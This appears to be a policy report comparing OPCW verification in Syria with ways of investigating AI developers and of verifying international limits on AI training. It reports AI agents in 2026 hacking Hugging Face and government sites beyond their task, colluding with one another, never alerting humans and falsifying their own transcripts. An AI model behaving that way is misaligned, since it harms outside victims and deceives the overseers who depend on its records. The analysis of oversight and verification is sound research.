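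Three weeks later, on 9 July, the Executive Council agreed by consensus to restore Syria's voting rights and its right to stand for election. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). At the same session, the Council approved arrangements for inspecting the two storage sites and for verifying destruction at al-Qutayfah.

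Syria had still not completed the three measures originally required for it to regain its rights. The Council could restore those rights anyway because the Conference had authorised it in November 2025 to take "any progress made" into account, while adding that this set no precedent. Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, stresses that Syria must still complete all the measures and that the decision did not certify its declaration or affect anyone's criminal responsibility.

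The Council's choice was reasonable because the suspension was meant to pressure a government that was withholding answers, and that government had gone. Keeping the suspension until the new authorities had resolved all 19 issues would have punished them for gaps in knowledge they had inherited.

In August inspectors confirmed that Syria's inventory matched its new declaration. They then verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs were Category 3 weapons, which ThePrint explains are unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemicals. Workers could destroy them mechanically, without neutralising any poison.

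Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias in July, visited Damascus in October. According to SANA, the Syrian state news agency, she told the Conference on 24 November that a team had identified more equipment in early November, probably connected with producing or using chemical weapons. The Syrian delegation asked for a joint roadmap and timetable for finishing the inspections and destruction. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that the delegation wants the special measures imposed on Syria to end.

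### What the Declaration Assessment Team got right

The DAT had maintained for a decade that Syria's declaration was incomplete and that what was missing might include warfare agents, munitions and production. Syria's amendment of June 2026 supports the team's view on munitions and production. The barrels contained warfare agents, although the OPCW has not said whether Syria had declared them. Critics had often treated the team's questions as bookkeeping or harassment, and that view is hard to defend after the discoveries.

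The team was much less able to say where the missing material was. It could follow a chemical trace in a declared plant back to an undeclared activity, but a trace would not lead it to bombs stored in another province. To find those, it needed information from defectors, intelligence services or the programme's own files, and permission to visit the sites. The sites visited in May were not on the list on which Syria had based its declaration.

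The quantities of chemical agent are still unclear. Before the new access, the OPCW could not account for at least 360 tons of mustard agent and five tons of sarin ingredients, according to Semafor's *US funding freeze impacts Syrian chemical weapons clean-up*. The munitions that Syria declared in June were empty. Nothing made public since comes close to explaining the missing mustard agent. Syria may have used it, destroyed it without records, hidden it somewhere inspectors have not reached, or never made as much as the figures suggest.

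This helps explain why no outstanding issue has closed since the inspectors returned. The OPCW has not publicly matched the discoveries to the numbered issues, and a new discovery may raise more questions than it answers.

Syria's current ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a completely accurate declaration ever to be possible. If he is right, the OPCW will eventually have to decide how much uncertainty it can accept. Insisting on an account of every shell would keep the case open indefinitely, but closing it early for political reasons could leave weapons undiscovered.

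### Evidence that has gone

Israel bombed many Syrian military sites after Assad fell. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the targets included "residual chemical weapons capabilities" that radicals might otherwise obtain. This was a real danger in the first days, when nobody was reliably guarding the stores. But the OPCW worried that the bombing had destroyed valuable evidence. Inspectors may still find chemical residues in a bombed store, but they can no longer count what was there or tell whether papers burned in the strike were important.

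Later strikes also interfered with inspections. Olabi said in September 2026 that the strikes had sometimes stopped the work completely and forced visits to be cancelled. The UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Türkiye, Pakistan and Colombia had raised similar concerns at a Council meeting in January.

Physical evidence also disappeared. The Syrian authorities had reported 75 undeclared cylinders in the Aleppo area, but the cylinders vanished, and the army command opened an investigation in connection with an OPCW visit there in late January 2026. Syria sent preliminary findings and promised more, but the OPCW's May report did not say what the cylinders had contained or who took them. They may have been ordinary industrial cylinders. Still, Syria could not protect evidence it had reported itself, and experts cited in Arab News' *What the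 discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warned that other weapons might be vulnerable to theft.

Part of the problem is capacity. An OPCW assessment sent to Council members in November 2025 listed shortages of trained staff and of equipment for entering sites safely and storing and destroying chemicals. A Syrian-led task force called Breath of Freedom, whose supporters include the United States and Germany, is helping to address these shortages.

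### Could a challenge inspection have found the sites?

Before 2024, a member state could have demanded a challenge inspection of any of these places if it had known where to send the team. It is unclear whether anyone knew. The OPCW has not said when governments supplied the information behind its list of more than 100 locations, and some of it may date from after Assad's fall. Israel evidently knew the locations of some chemical sites, since it bombed them within days of his fall. But Israel has not ratified the Convention, so it could not have requested an inspection itself. It would have had to share its intelligence with a member state and persuade that state to make the request.

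Even with a list of locations, a state requesting a challenge inspection under Article IX would also have struggled to choose a good target. Inspectors had visited 20-odd locations by May 2026 and thought at least four might be declarable, so a state picking one of these at random would have had roughly a one in five chance of choosing well. This is only a rough estimate, because the visits included some sites Syria had already declared and the analysis was unfinished. The May deployment to high-priority sites did better, but those inspectors had the help of a friendly government and could move on to the next site if one was empty. A state using Article IX would have had to defend its request before the Council if the site was empty.

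Even if inspectors had known the right address, their chances of finding evidence would have depended on what was there. Syrian troops could have driven away a few dozen empty bombs on the first night. The leaking barrels would have been harder to hide. In five days, the troops might have dug them up, but they probably couldn't have cleaned the soil, and inspectors looking for listed nerve agents could have found the contamination. A production facility would also have been a reasonable target if it still contained large equipment.

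A well-informed challenge inspection might have exposed one or two of the hidden sites and proved that the declaration was false. That would have been useful in 2016 or 2018, when Syria's defenders still called the DAT's doubts political. But it could not have established the full extent of the programme. Inspectors needed the archives, the former staff and repeated visits to do that, and they got these only because the government changed. Before 2024, the OPCW lacked site locations and a cooperative host more than it lacked inspection rights.

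### Russia still disputes the findings

Russia welcomed Syria's cooperation and the return of Syria's rights, but it rejects much of what that cooperation has produced. In January 2026 its representative told the Security Council that the OPCW had fabricated evidence and relied on "mock witnesses" for years. In September he objected that the Secretariat was attributing the discoveries to Assad's government without clear, verifiable evidence. He said that armed groups had held much of the country and that Islamic State had the skills to make chemical weapons.

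He was right about Islamic State, which the IIT itself blamed for a mustard attack on Marea. But a group without an air force would have little reason to stockpile aerial bombs. The May deployment also covered the northern coast, most of which Assad's government held throughout the war and where Russia had its main air base. Syria has since declared the munitions as part of the programme it inherited.

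That declaration is not independent proof, because the new rulers are Assad's former enemies and gain from discrediting him. Denmark told the Council that the Syrian military had uncovered some of the material since June. A sceptic can therefore ask who controlled a site before the inspectors arrived, much as Russia once questioned soil that the White Helmets had collected at Khan Shaykhun. It would be very hard to fake dozens of bombs and tens of thousands of pages that agree with each other and with ten years of OPCW files. But the OPCW announced the May discovery in a single sentence of a monthly report, and it could answer the objection better by publishing photographs, markings and selected documents.

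Russia also objects on procedural grounds, arguing that Breath of Freedom has no authority from the OPCW and that the Council set a dangerous precedent in October 2025 by allowing faster, on-site destruction of chemical weapons in Syria. The worry that fast destruction could destroy evidence is legitimate, and Abdulghany, who has no sympathy for Assad, also wants samples and records preserved for future trials. The OPCW says its plans for such destruction must include verifying it and preserving evidence. The 42 bombs seem to have gone through the ordinary procedure, since the Council had approved a detailed verification plan for them.

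At the same September meeting, Nakamitsu reaffirmed the UN's support for the OPCW's impartiality, and Western members praised its results. These statements are unlikely to persuade Russia, because accepting the discoveries would mean admitting it had spent a decade defending a false declaration.

### The money runs short

In the spring of 2026 six more states joined the donors to the Trust Fund for Syria Missions, including the Philippines, which had voted against creating the IIT. By August the fund covered the expected costs for 2026 and 2027, according to the United States. But problems began with the OPCW's regular budget, which is financed by compulsory dues and which the work in Syria also depends on.

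On 23 November 2026 Dallafior told the Conference that members had failed to pay about €20 million in dues for the year, a quarter of the budget. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that all divisions of the Secretariat were to pause operational activities from 1 December and review their plans for 2027. She told staff by email that the pause would include deployments to Syria. The OPCW had already used up an €8 million reserve.

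The United States owes most of the missing money. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), Greg Koblentz, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, said that as of October the country had paid only a fifth of its €17 million contribution for 2026. That would leave about €13.6 million unpaid. In September, the US government had praised the work in Syria and thanked the trust fund's donors.

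Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but for specific trust funds, so the money could not cover the shortfall in the regular budget. These figures come from Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026), an Egyptian news report that dates the possible suspension to 1 January 2027. Dallafior's statements to the Conference and to her staff are better evidence, and they give December. In the last week of November the pause was still planned, and no date had been announced for inspectors to resume their trips to Syria.

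## How have suspicions and incidents involving AI developers been investigated so far?

AI has no counterpart to the OPCW. The inquiries of 2026 all concerned companies, accidents during AI development, or domestic law, and none tested whether a state was complying with an international agreement on AI. They still show how much outsiders can learn about an AI developer, and how far this depends on the developer's consent. Several followed from one event in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself in many steps.

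### OpenAI asks for a review

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and Hugging Face was not one of their assigned targets. OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible for the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

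Hugging Face had its own records, and by the end of July it had published a technical account of the attack, which Fortune (2026) described. This made it harder for OpenAI to play down what had happened on Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI held the records of the agents' instructions and reasoning.

On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done. It also said two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. No regulator had ordered this work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the assessment and limited the period it covered. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a joint 91-page report.

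In the joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. These included which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, and whether they had worked together or concealed their actions. Six questions closely followed a list that METR had published earlier. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, and the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible. The question was also convenient for OpenAI, since it could shift some of the blame to another organisation's test.

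The agreement left out several questions that a regulator would probably have asked. The reviewers did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted investigations to cover root causes as well, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The three reviewers had six days on site at OpenAI.

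### Were the records complete?

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts, which are logs of an agent's actions and written reasoning, and part of the message board the agents had used to communicate. OpenAI staff had selected the transcripts. The reviewers asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full contents of the message board, some of it late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

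On their second visit, in early August, the reviewers tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the author of only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

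OpenAI then invited the reviewers back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search that the reviewers could understand and check. The reviewers already had some of these, so they now had roughly 1,300 in total. They repeated the test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and what was probably the responsible agent for six more.

The first set of transcripts from OpenAI covered less than a third of the activity, although nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. The reviewers discovered the gap by comparing the transcripts with the agents' messages, much as the DAT compared Syria's production records with its declaration. But because OpenAI supplied both sets of records, the reviewers could not have detected agents whose messages and transcripts were both missing.

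Other gaps remained:

- The reviewers could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.
- OpenAI had replaced a software system on 6 July, before the attack, and this erased the agents' earlier messages. The reviewers saw one transcript from before that date and had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.
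- The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The reviewers found no sign of larger changes but could not rule them out.

The reviewers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI assistants based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The reviewers could not rule out that the assistants had misled them. When the OPCW analyses a sample, it uses two laboratories that the suspected state does not run. Having another company's model read the same transcripts would have been a similar precaution, although OpenAI might not have wanted to show them to a competitor's product.

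### Who controlled the text?

METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the joint report. The reviewers had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed redactions. They stated that it had not. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property, so they paraphrased the rest.

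OpenAI commented on four drafts between 2 and 24 August. Both reports came out two days later, four weeks after the agreement and about six weeks after the attack. The reviewers spent much of that time on data they had asked for, and their evidence improved greatly, so it would be unfair to call all of it delay.

The reviewers changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the report in response to OpenAI's comments. They also disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but said they stood by their conclusions. Any reviewer who depends on future invitations will feel the same pressure.

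Still, OpenAI did not use its powers to produce a flattering report. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent actually alerted one.

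Some of the most damaging facts are in OpenAI's own report. The company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also contains a plan to secure its research systems, monitor agents' reasoning and centralise its response to incidents. METR and Redwood did not see this report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The admissions are credible because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but no outsider has confirmed that they are complete.

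### The breach that Australia did not notice

On 18 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent reached non-public statistics but, according to OpenAI, no personal health records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, when it reviewed its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

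A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised. Kwon said the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

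At the hearing, OpenAI apologised, made promises and publicly explained the delay. The committee had to ask the company what had happened, so the hearing could not produce an independent account of the breach. The government has set up a task force and is reviewing its own computer systems and whether the agent's actions broke Australian law. It may be able to compare OpenAI's account with the portal's logs, if those have survived.

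Searching a developer's records is also a very large job. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 specialised processors to review around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A committee of 12 politicians could not repeat that search even if OpenAI gave it every file.

Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and notifies those affected by an incident before it fully understands what happened. The week before, it had told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same hearing that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

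Within days, Anthropic disclosed other incidents. Its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, and one of its models had sent police a false tip in a murder case, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The US government then told AI companies to notify the victims of such incidents and fix the problems. The government's new AI oversight office, the Super Intelligence Force, said Anthropic had told it that the activity had stopped, but did not claim to have checked this.

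Outsiders sometimes detect incidents themselves. The Insider reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. OpenAI's records would be the obvious place to confirm the link.

### Powers to demand answers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, the kind that underlie products such as ChatGPT. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

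The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself.

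It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the related procedure for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but can be fined for misleading the Commission if it does. If the same rule applied to these requests, the companies did not have to answer them.

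OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to them about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office wrote after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. These may well be the August requests on safety, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the August requests in similar terms.

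Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). One likely reason is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack primarily to a research model that the company used only internally. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the Commission's powers are weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

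In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce its demands, which neither METR nor Redwood could do. But it normally investigates in private, so the public may learn less from it than from the reviewers OpenAI invited.

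### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators a continuing place inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic chose METR, six of whose employees were to receive access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, except to user data, legal matters and the design of its models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR published but could require redactions in certain categories. It was also talking to other evaluators, including Hugging Face.

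METR had already been reviewing parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's own assessment of its models' dangers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under an older agreement and saw only the company's internal version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data.

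| Review | What the outsiders saw | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI, August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine researchers | Redact any non-public information |
| Misalignment (Anthropic, October) | The internal risk report | Veto publication or redact anything; it did neither |
| Automated research (Anthropic, November) | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

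The November terms still let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the limited categories in its announcement. This may be because that review was part of an 11-week assessment, which must have begun in August, before Amodei made his promise.

The November review also shows that an invited evaluator can publicly disagree with its host. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

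The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, during the same assessment, METR learned that Anthropic had several unreleased models and when it had finished training them. The most recent training run had ended in September or October, weeks before METR published. A government worried about secret AI development would want this kind of information. However, Anthropic volunteered it, and a company with something to hide could decline to invite any assessor.

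### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Only one arrangement from 2026 concerns relations between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. China confirmed the dialogue the next day, and the two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

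As announced, the channel provides for communication but not inspection. If agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into an American company, the US government could ask the Chinese government about it. It would then be in much the same position as the Australian committee, with its own logs and the other party's explanation.

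## Would bodies like those used in Syria suit suspicions about AI better than challenge inspections?

No treaty yet limits the size of the AI models a country may train, so the only agreements to compare with the Chemical Weapons Convention are proposals. Several borrow its challenge inspections. They borrow much less from the bodies that did most of the OPCW's work in Syria, although such bodies would be better than challenge inspections for investigating some suspicions about AI.

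### What the proposals borrow

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. One is data centre inspections, which it suggests members could demand at short notice, "similar to those conducted by" the OPCW. The OPCW has never conducted a challenge inspection, the kind that members can demand. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists both fact-finding missions and challenge inspections among the OPCW's powers, but its lessons for AI include only challenge inspections. It also says that the authority to conduct them has been crucial to the Convention's effectiveness. The right to demand an inspection may deter cheating even if no member uses it, but Syria is poor evidence that it did.

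In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system that could pause the largest training runs. It would copy the Convention's declarations and oversight body, and allow challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a limit on computing. They argue that the OPCW's checks make it hard to run a secret weapons programme undetected. Syria only partly supports this. The DAT detected that the declaration was incomplete, but nobody found the hidden bombs and rockets until a new government let inspectors look for them.

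The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted the treaty that borrows from the Convention in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Its article on disputes draws on Article IX of the Convention but shortens the deadlines. A state under suspicion must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, instead of the Convention's ten. If the Executive Council then calls for a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The draft improves on the Convention by letting the Council propose an inspection based on an analysis by the treaty's technical staff, so no government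 has to make the accusation itself.

The draft's voting rule makes inspections much easier to block than the Convention's does. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft, it goes ahead only if the draft's own Council agrees unanimously. That Council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. The draft partly makes up for this at declared sites, where American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve large training runs in person, but a state that wanted to cheat would presumably do so at undeclared sites.

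Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, offers a way around the veto. His 28 possible checks include international search warrants modelled on challenge inspections, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted before anyone knew who would come under suspicion. He also suggests interviews with researchers, resident auditors, and software that reviews a company's code and reports only possible violations. A Syrian-style investigation would need most of these tools, but Scher deliberately leaves open who would use them. The 2025 draft comes closer to creating a fact-finding body, because it lets the Council ask technical staff to compile documents and hold closed sessions on a dispute, but it does not require them to publish a finding.

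### A cluster that could train a model in a month

Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10^26 operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described that figure as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, though not for a ban. Suppose also that State B has declared a data centre with 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and in practice achieves 40 per cent of that.

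The whole cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 4 × 10^19, operations a second. That is about 3.5 × 10^24 a day, so it passes 10^26 after 29 days. It would pass the much lower limit in the 2025 draft in seven hours.

B says the chips have only run finished models to answer users' requests. State A has noticed that the site's electricity use no longer falls at night, and suspects that B is training a new model. The arithmetic can't settle this, because the chips would perform the same number of operations whether B was training a model or answering requests. One of the checks Belfield describes can't settle it either. In that check, an auditor sends puzzles to random chips and sees whether they reply in time. This shows whether a chip is busy, which B already admits, but not what it is computing. The electricity use is weak evidence, since B may have found customers in another time zone.

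Suppose B is in fact training a model, and A acts on the tenth day, when the run is about a third complete.

### Sending in a challenge inspection

Under the Convention's timetable, B could keep the inspectors out for about five days, so they would enter on day 15, with the run half finished. Under the draft's timetable, they could enter on day 11 if the Council agreed at once. If A first asked B for an explanation and waited the full ten days the Convention allows, B could complete another third of the run in the meantime.

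The inspectors could soon confirm that the building held about 100,000 chips and see how B had connected them. If the run was still going, checking a random sample of servers might expose it. If half the servers were taking part, a random sample of ten would miss the run only about once in a thousand times.

However, B would have had at least a day to stop the run, which its staff could do in minutes. They could then delete or encrypt the saved versions of the model and load an ordinary chatbot. The draft lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site, but those searches would not detect a copy sent out over the network. Its article on challenge inspections also does not oblige the host to preserve any records.

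Managed access would also leave inspectors with much less evidence in a data centre than at a chemical plant. Under the Convention, B may cover displays and log off its computers. Inspectors at a plant can still examine the pipes and drains, but a data centre's computers hold nearly all the evidence. If inspectors could read everything on them, they might leave with the training code, customers' conversations and the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. In their survey of verification methods, Wasil and colleagues propose giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden run but not enough to see exactly what the chips were doing. They think this would probably require chips that record their own activity, and they acknowledge that a host could doctor the logs.

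*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) shows the same gap. It rates physical inspections of data centres as possible today, but it also cites a scheme for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with monitoring designed to catch active deception. The scheme's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could count B's chips now but could not yet reliably establish what a dishonest host had used them for.

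Arriving early also creates a legal problem. On day 11 the run has used only 38 per cent of the permitted operations, so B has not yet broken the limit. The agreement would need a separate duty to report large runs before they start, like the one in the 2025 draft. B would then have been in breach within minutes of starting the run.

### Testing B's declaration

An AI counterpart to the DAT would check what states declared about their chips, data centres and training runs. The draft treaty would require every member to register each cluster larger than 16 H100s, with the location, number and serial numbers of the chips, and to update the register at least every 90 days. The team could compare the register with manufacturers' sales and customs records, then visit sites and read serial numbers. These checks should work better than they did with Syrian munitions, because few companies make advanced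 chips and they keep good records of expensive goods.

In this case the register is accurate, and the team has to test B's account of how it used the chips. One method is to compare the cluster's work with the usage B billed to customers. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it processes. If B's main model uses 100 billion parameters per token, the cluster's daily work would be enough for about 17 trillion tokens. If B's billing records show only 5 trillion, B has to explain the remaining 70 per cent or so of the work.

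B might say that its own staff used the model heavily, or that the chips were running safety tests, and either could be true. Training can also look a lot like serving users, because in some methods the model spends much of its time writing answers, which the developer then uses to improve it. As in Syria, each explanation would lead to further questions, and the list of outstanding issues could grow while B kept cooperating.

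If the team started only on day 10, it would probably still be exchanging documents when the run ended. A team that had already been at work for a year would be far more useful, because it would know the site's normal electricity use and customer traffic and might have noticed the change before A did.

This team could do much of its work without seeing weights or code. It would need the total number of tokens, but not the conversations. B would still reveal its computing capacity and how much business it did, which its rivals would like to know.

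### Establishing whether a forbidden run took place

A counterpart to the FFM would determine only whether B had carried out a forbidden run or deployed a forbidden model. It would collect job records, saved versions of the model, electricity data and testimony, and could grade this evidence by custody, as the OPCW did. Logs that inspectors copied themselves on day 11 would count as primary evidence, while logs that B handed over two months later would need support from other sources. The team could also check one set of records against another, as the outside reviewers did with OpenAI's transcripts.

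If B refused entry, the team could still talk to former employees abroad, suppliers and customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and rates this as highly feasible within a year. That seems optimistic for an engineer whose family still lives in B. It also suggests asylum for whistleblowers, which Scher would extend to their families.

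The team would have more evidence if B released the new model, because outsiders could then test whether it was much more capable than B's declared training runs could explain. If it was, that would be some evidence of undeclared training, but B might instead have found better training data or methods. If a model harmed outsiders, they might have their own records, as Hugging Face did.

If the team took 12 weeks, as the FFM did on Khan Shaykhun, B's cluster could perform 2.9 × 10^26 operations in that time, nearly three times the limit. If B had deleted its files and nobody talked, the team might have to report that it could not establish what happened, as the FFM did in most of its cases. To reach a firmer conclusion, it would need access to some of B's most valuable secrets, including parts of the code and perhaps a saved model.

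### Finding out who ordered it

The central dispute in Syria was who had used chemical weapons, because several armed forces were fighting there. Attribution would matter less for deciding whether B had broken an AI agreement. Under the 2025 draft, each member must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from exceeding the limits, so B would be responsible even if a company had exceeded them without B's knowledge.

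Other members would still want to know who gave the order, because a government that hid a training run calls for a different response from one that a company deceived. The order might also have come from a customer in a third country who had rented the chips. A counterpart to the IIT would look at who approved the budget, whose credentials were used to start the run and what managers told the government. It could do this without access to the weights, but it would read internal messages and learn the names of staff, some of whom might be prosecuted at home for talking to it.

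The IIT could safely assume that somebody had ordered the helicopters into the air, but an AI team could not always assume that somebody had ordered a training run. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents went beyond their assigned task without being told to. If an agent had started a run on its own, the team would have to ask who was supposed to be supervising the agent.

The four procedures would have different strengths in B's case:

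| Procedure | When it could first help | Best evidence | Secrets most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Day 11 to day 15 | The chips, and any run still in progress | Weights, code and conversations, if inspectors can read the computers |
| Declaration team | Before day 10 if already at work, otherwise probably after the run | A mismatch between computing and declared use | Capacity and customer figures |
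| Fact-finding team | After weeks or months | Job records, saved models, testimony | Code, weights, identities of witnesses |
| Attribution team | After the fact-finders have reported | Approvals, credentials, internal messages | Staff names, company and government correspondence |

### Where the comparison with Syria fails

In Syria, inspectors could still find evidence in soil and equipment that contradicted the government's account years after the event. But a country suspected of breaking an AI agreement could destroy the best evidence against it in an afternoon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that nothing similar can detect in advance the harm an AI system may do. This is less of a problem for an agreement about computing, since inspectors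 can count chips and measure electricity. They could use those measurements to work out how much computing the country had done, but not what it was for.

A different difficulty is that models are easy to copy. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive. Inspectors can watch workers destroy a bomb, but they could not confirm that B had destroyed every copy of a model. Easy copying can also help investigators, because an engineer who wanted to expose the run could carry out the proof on a pocket-sized drive.

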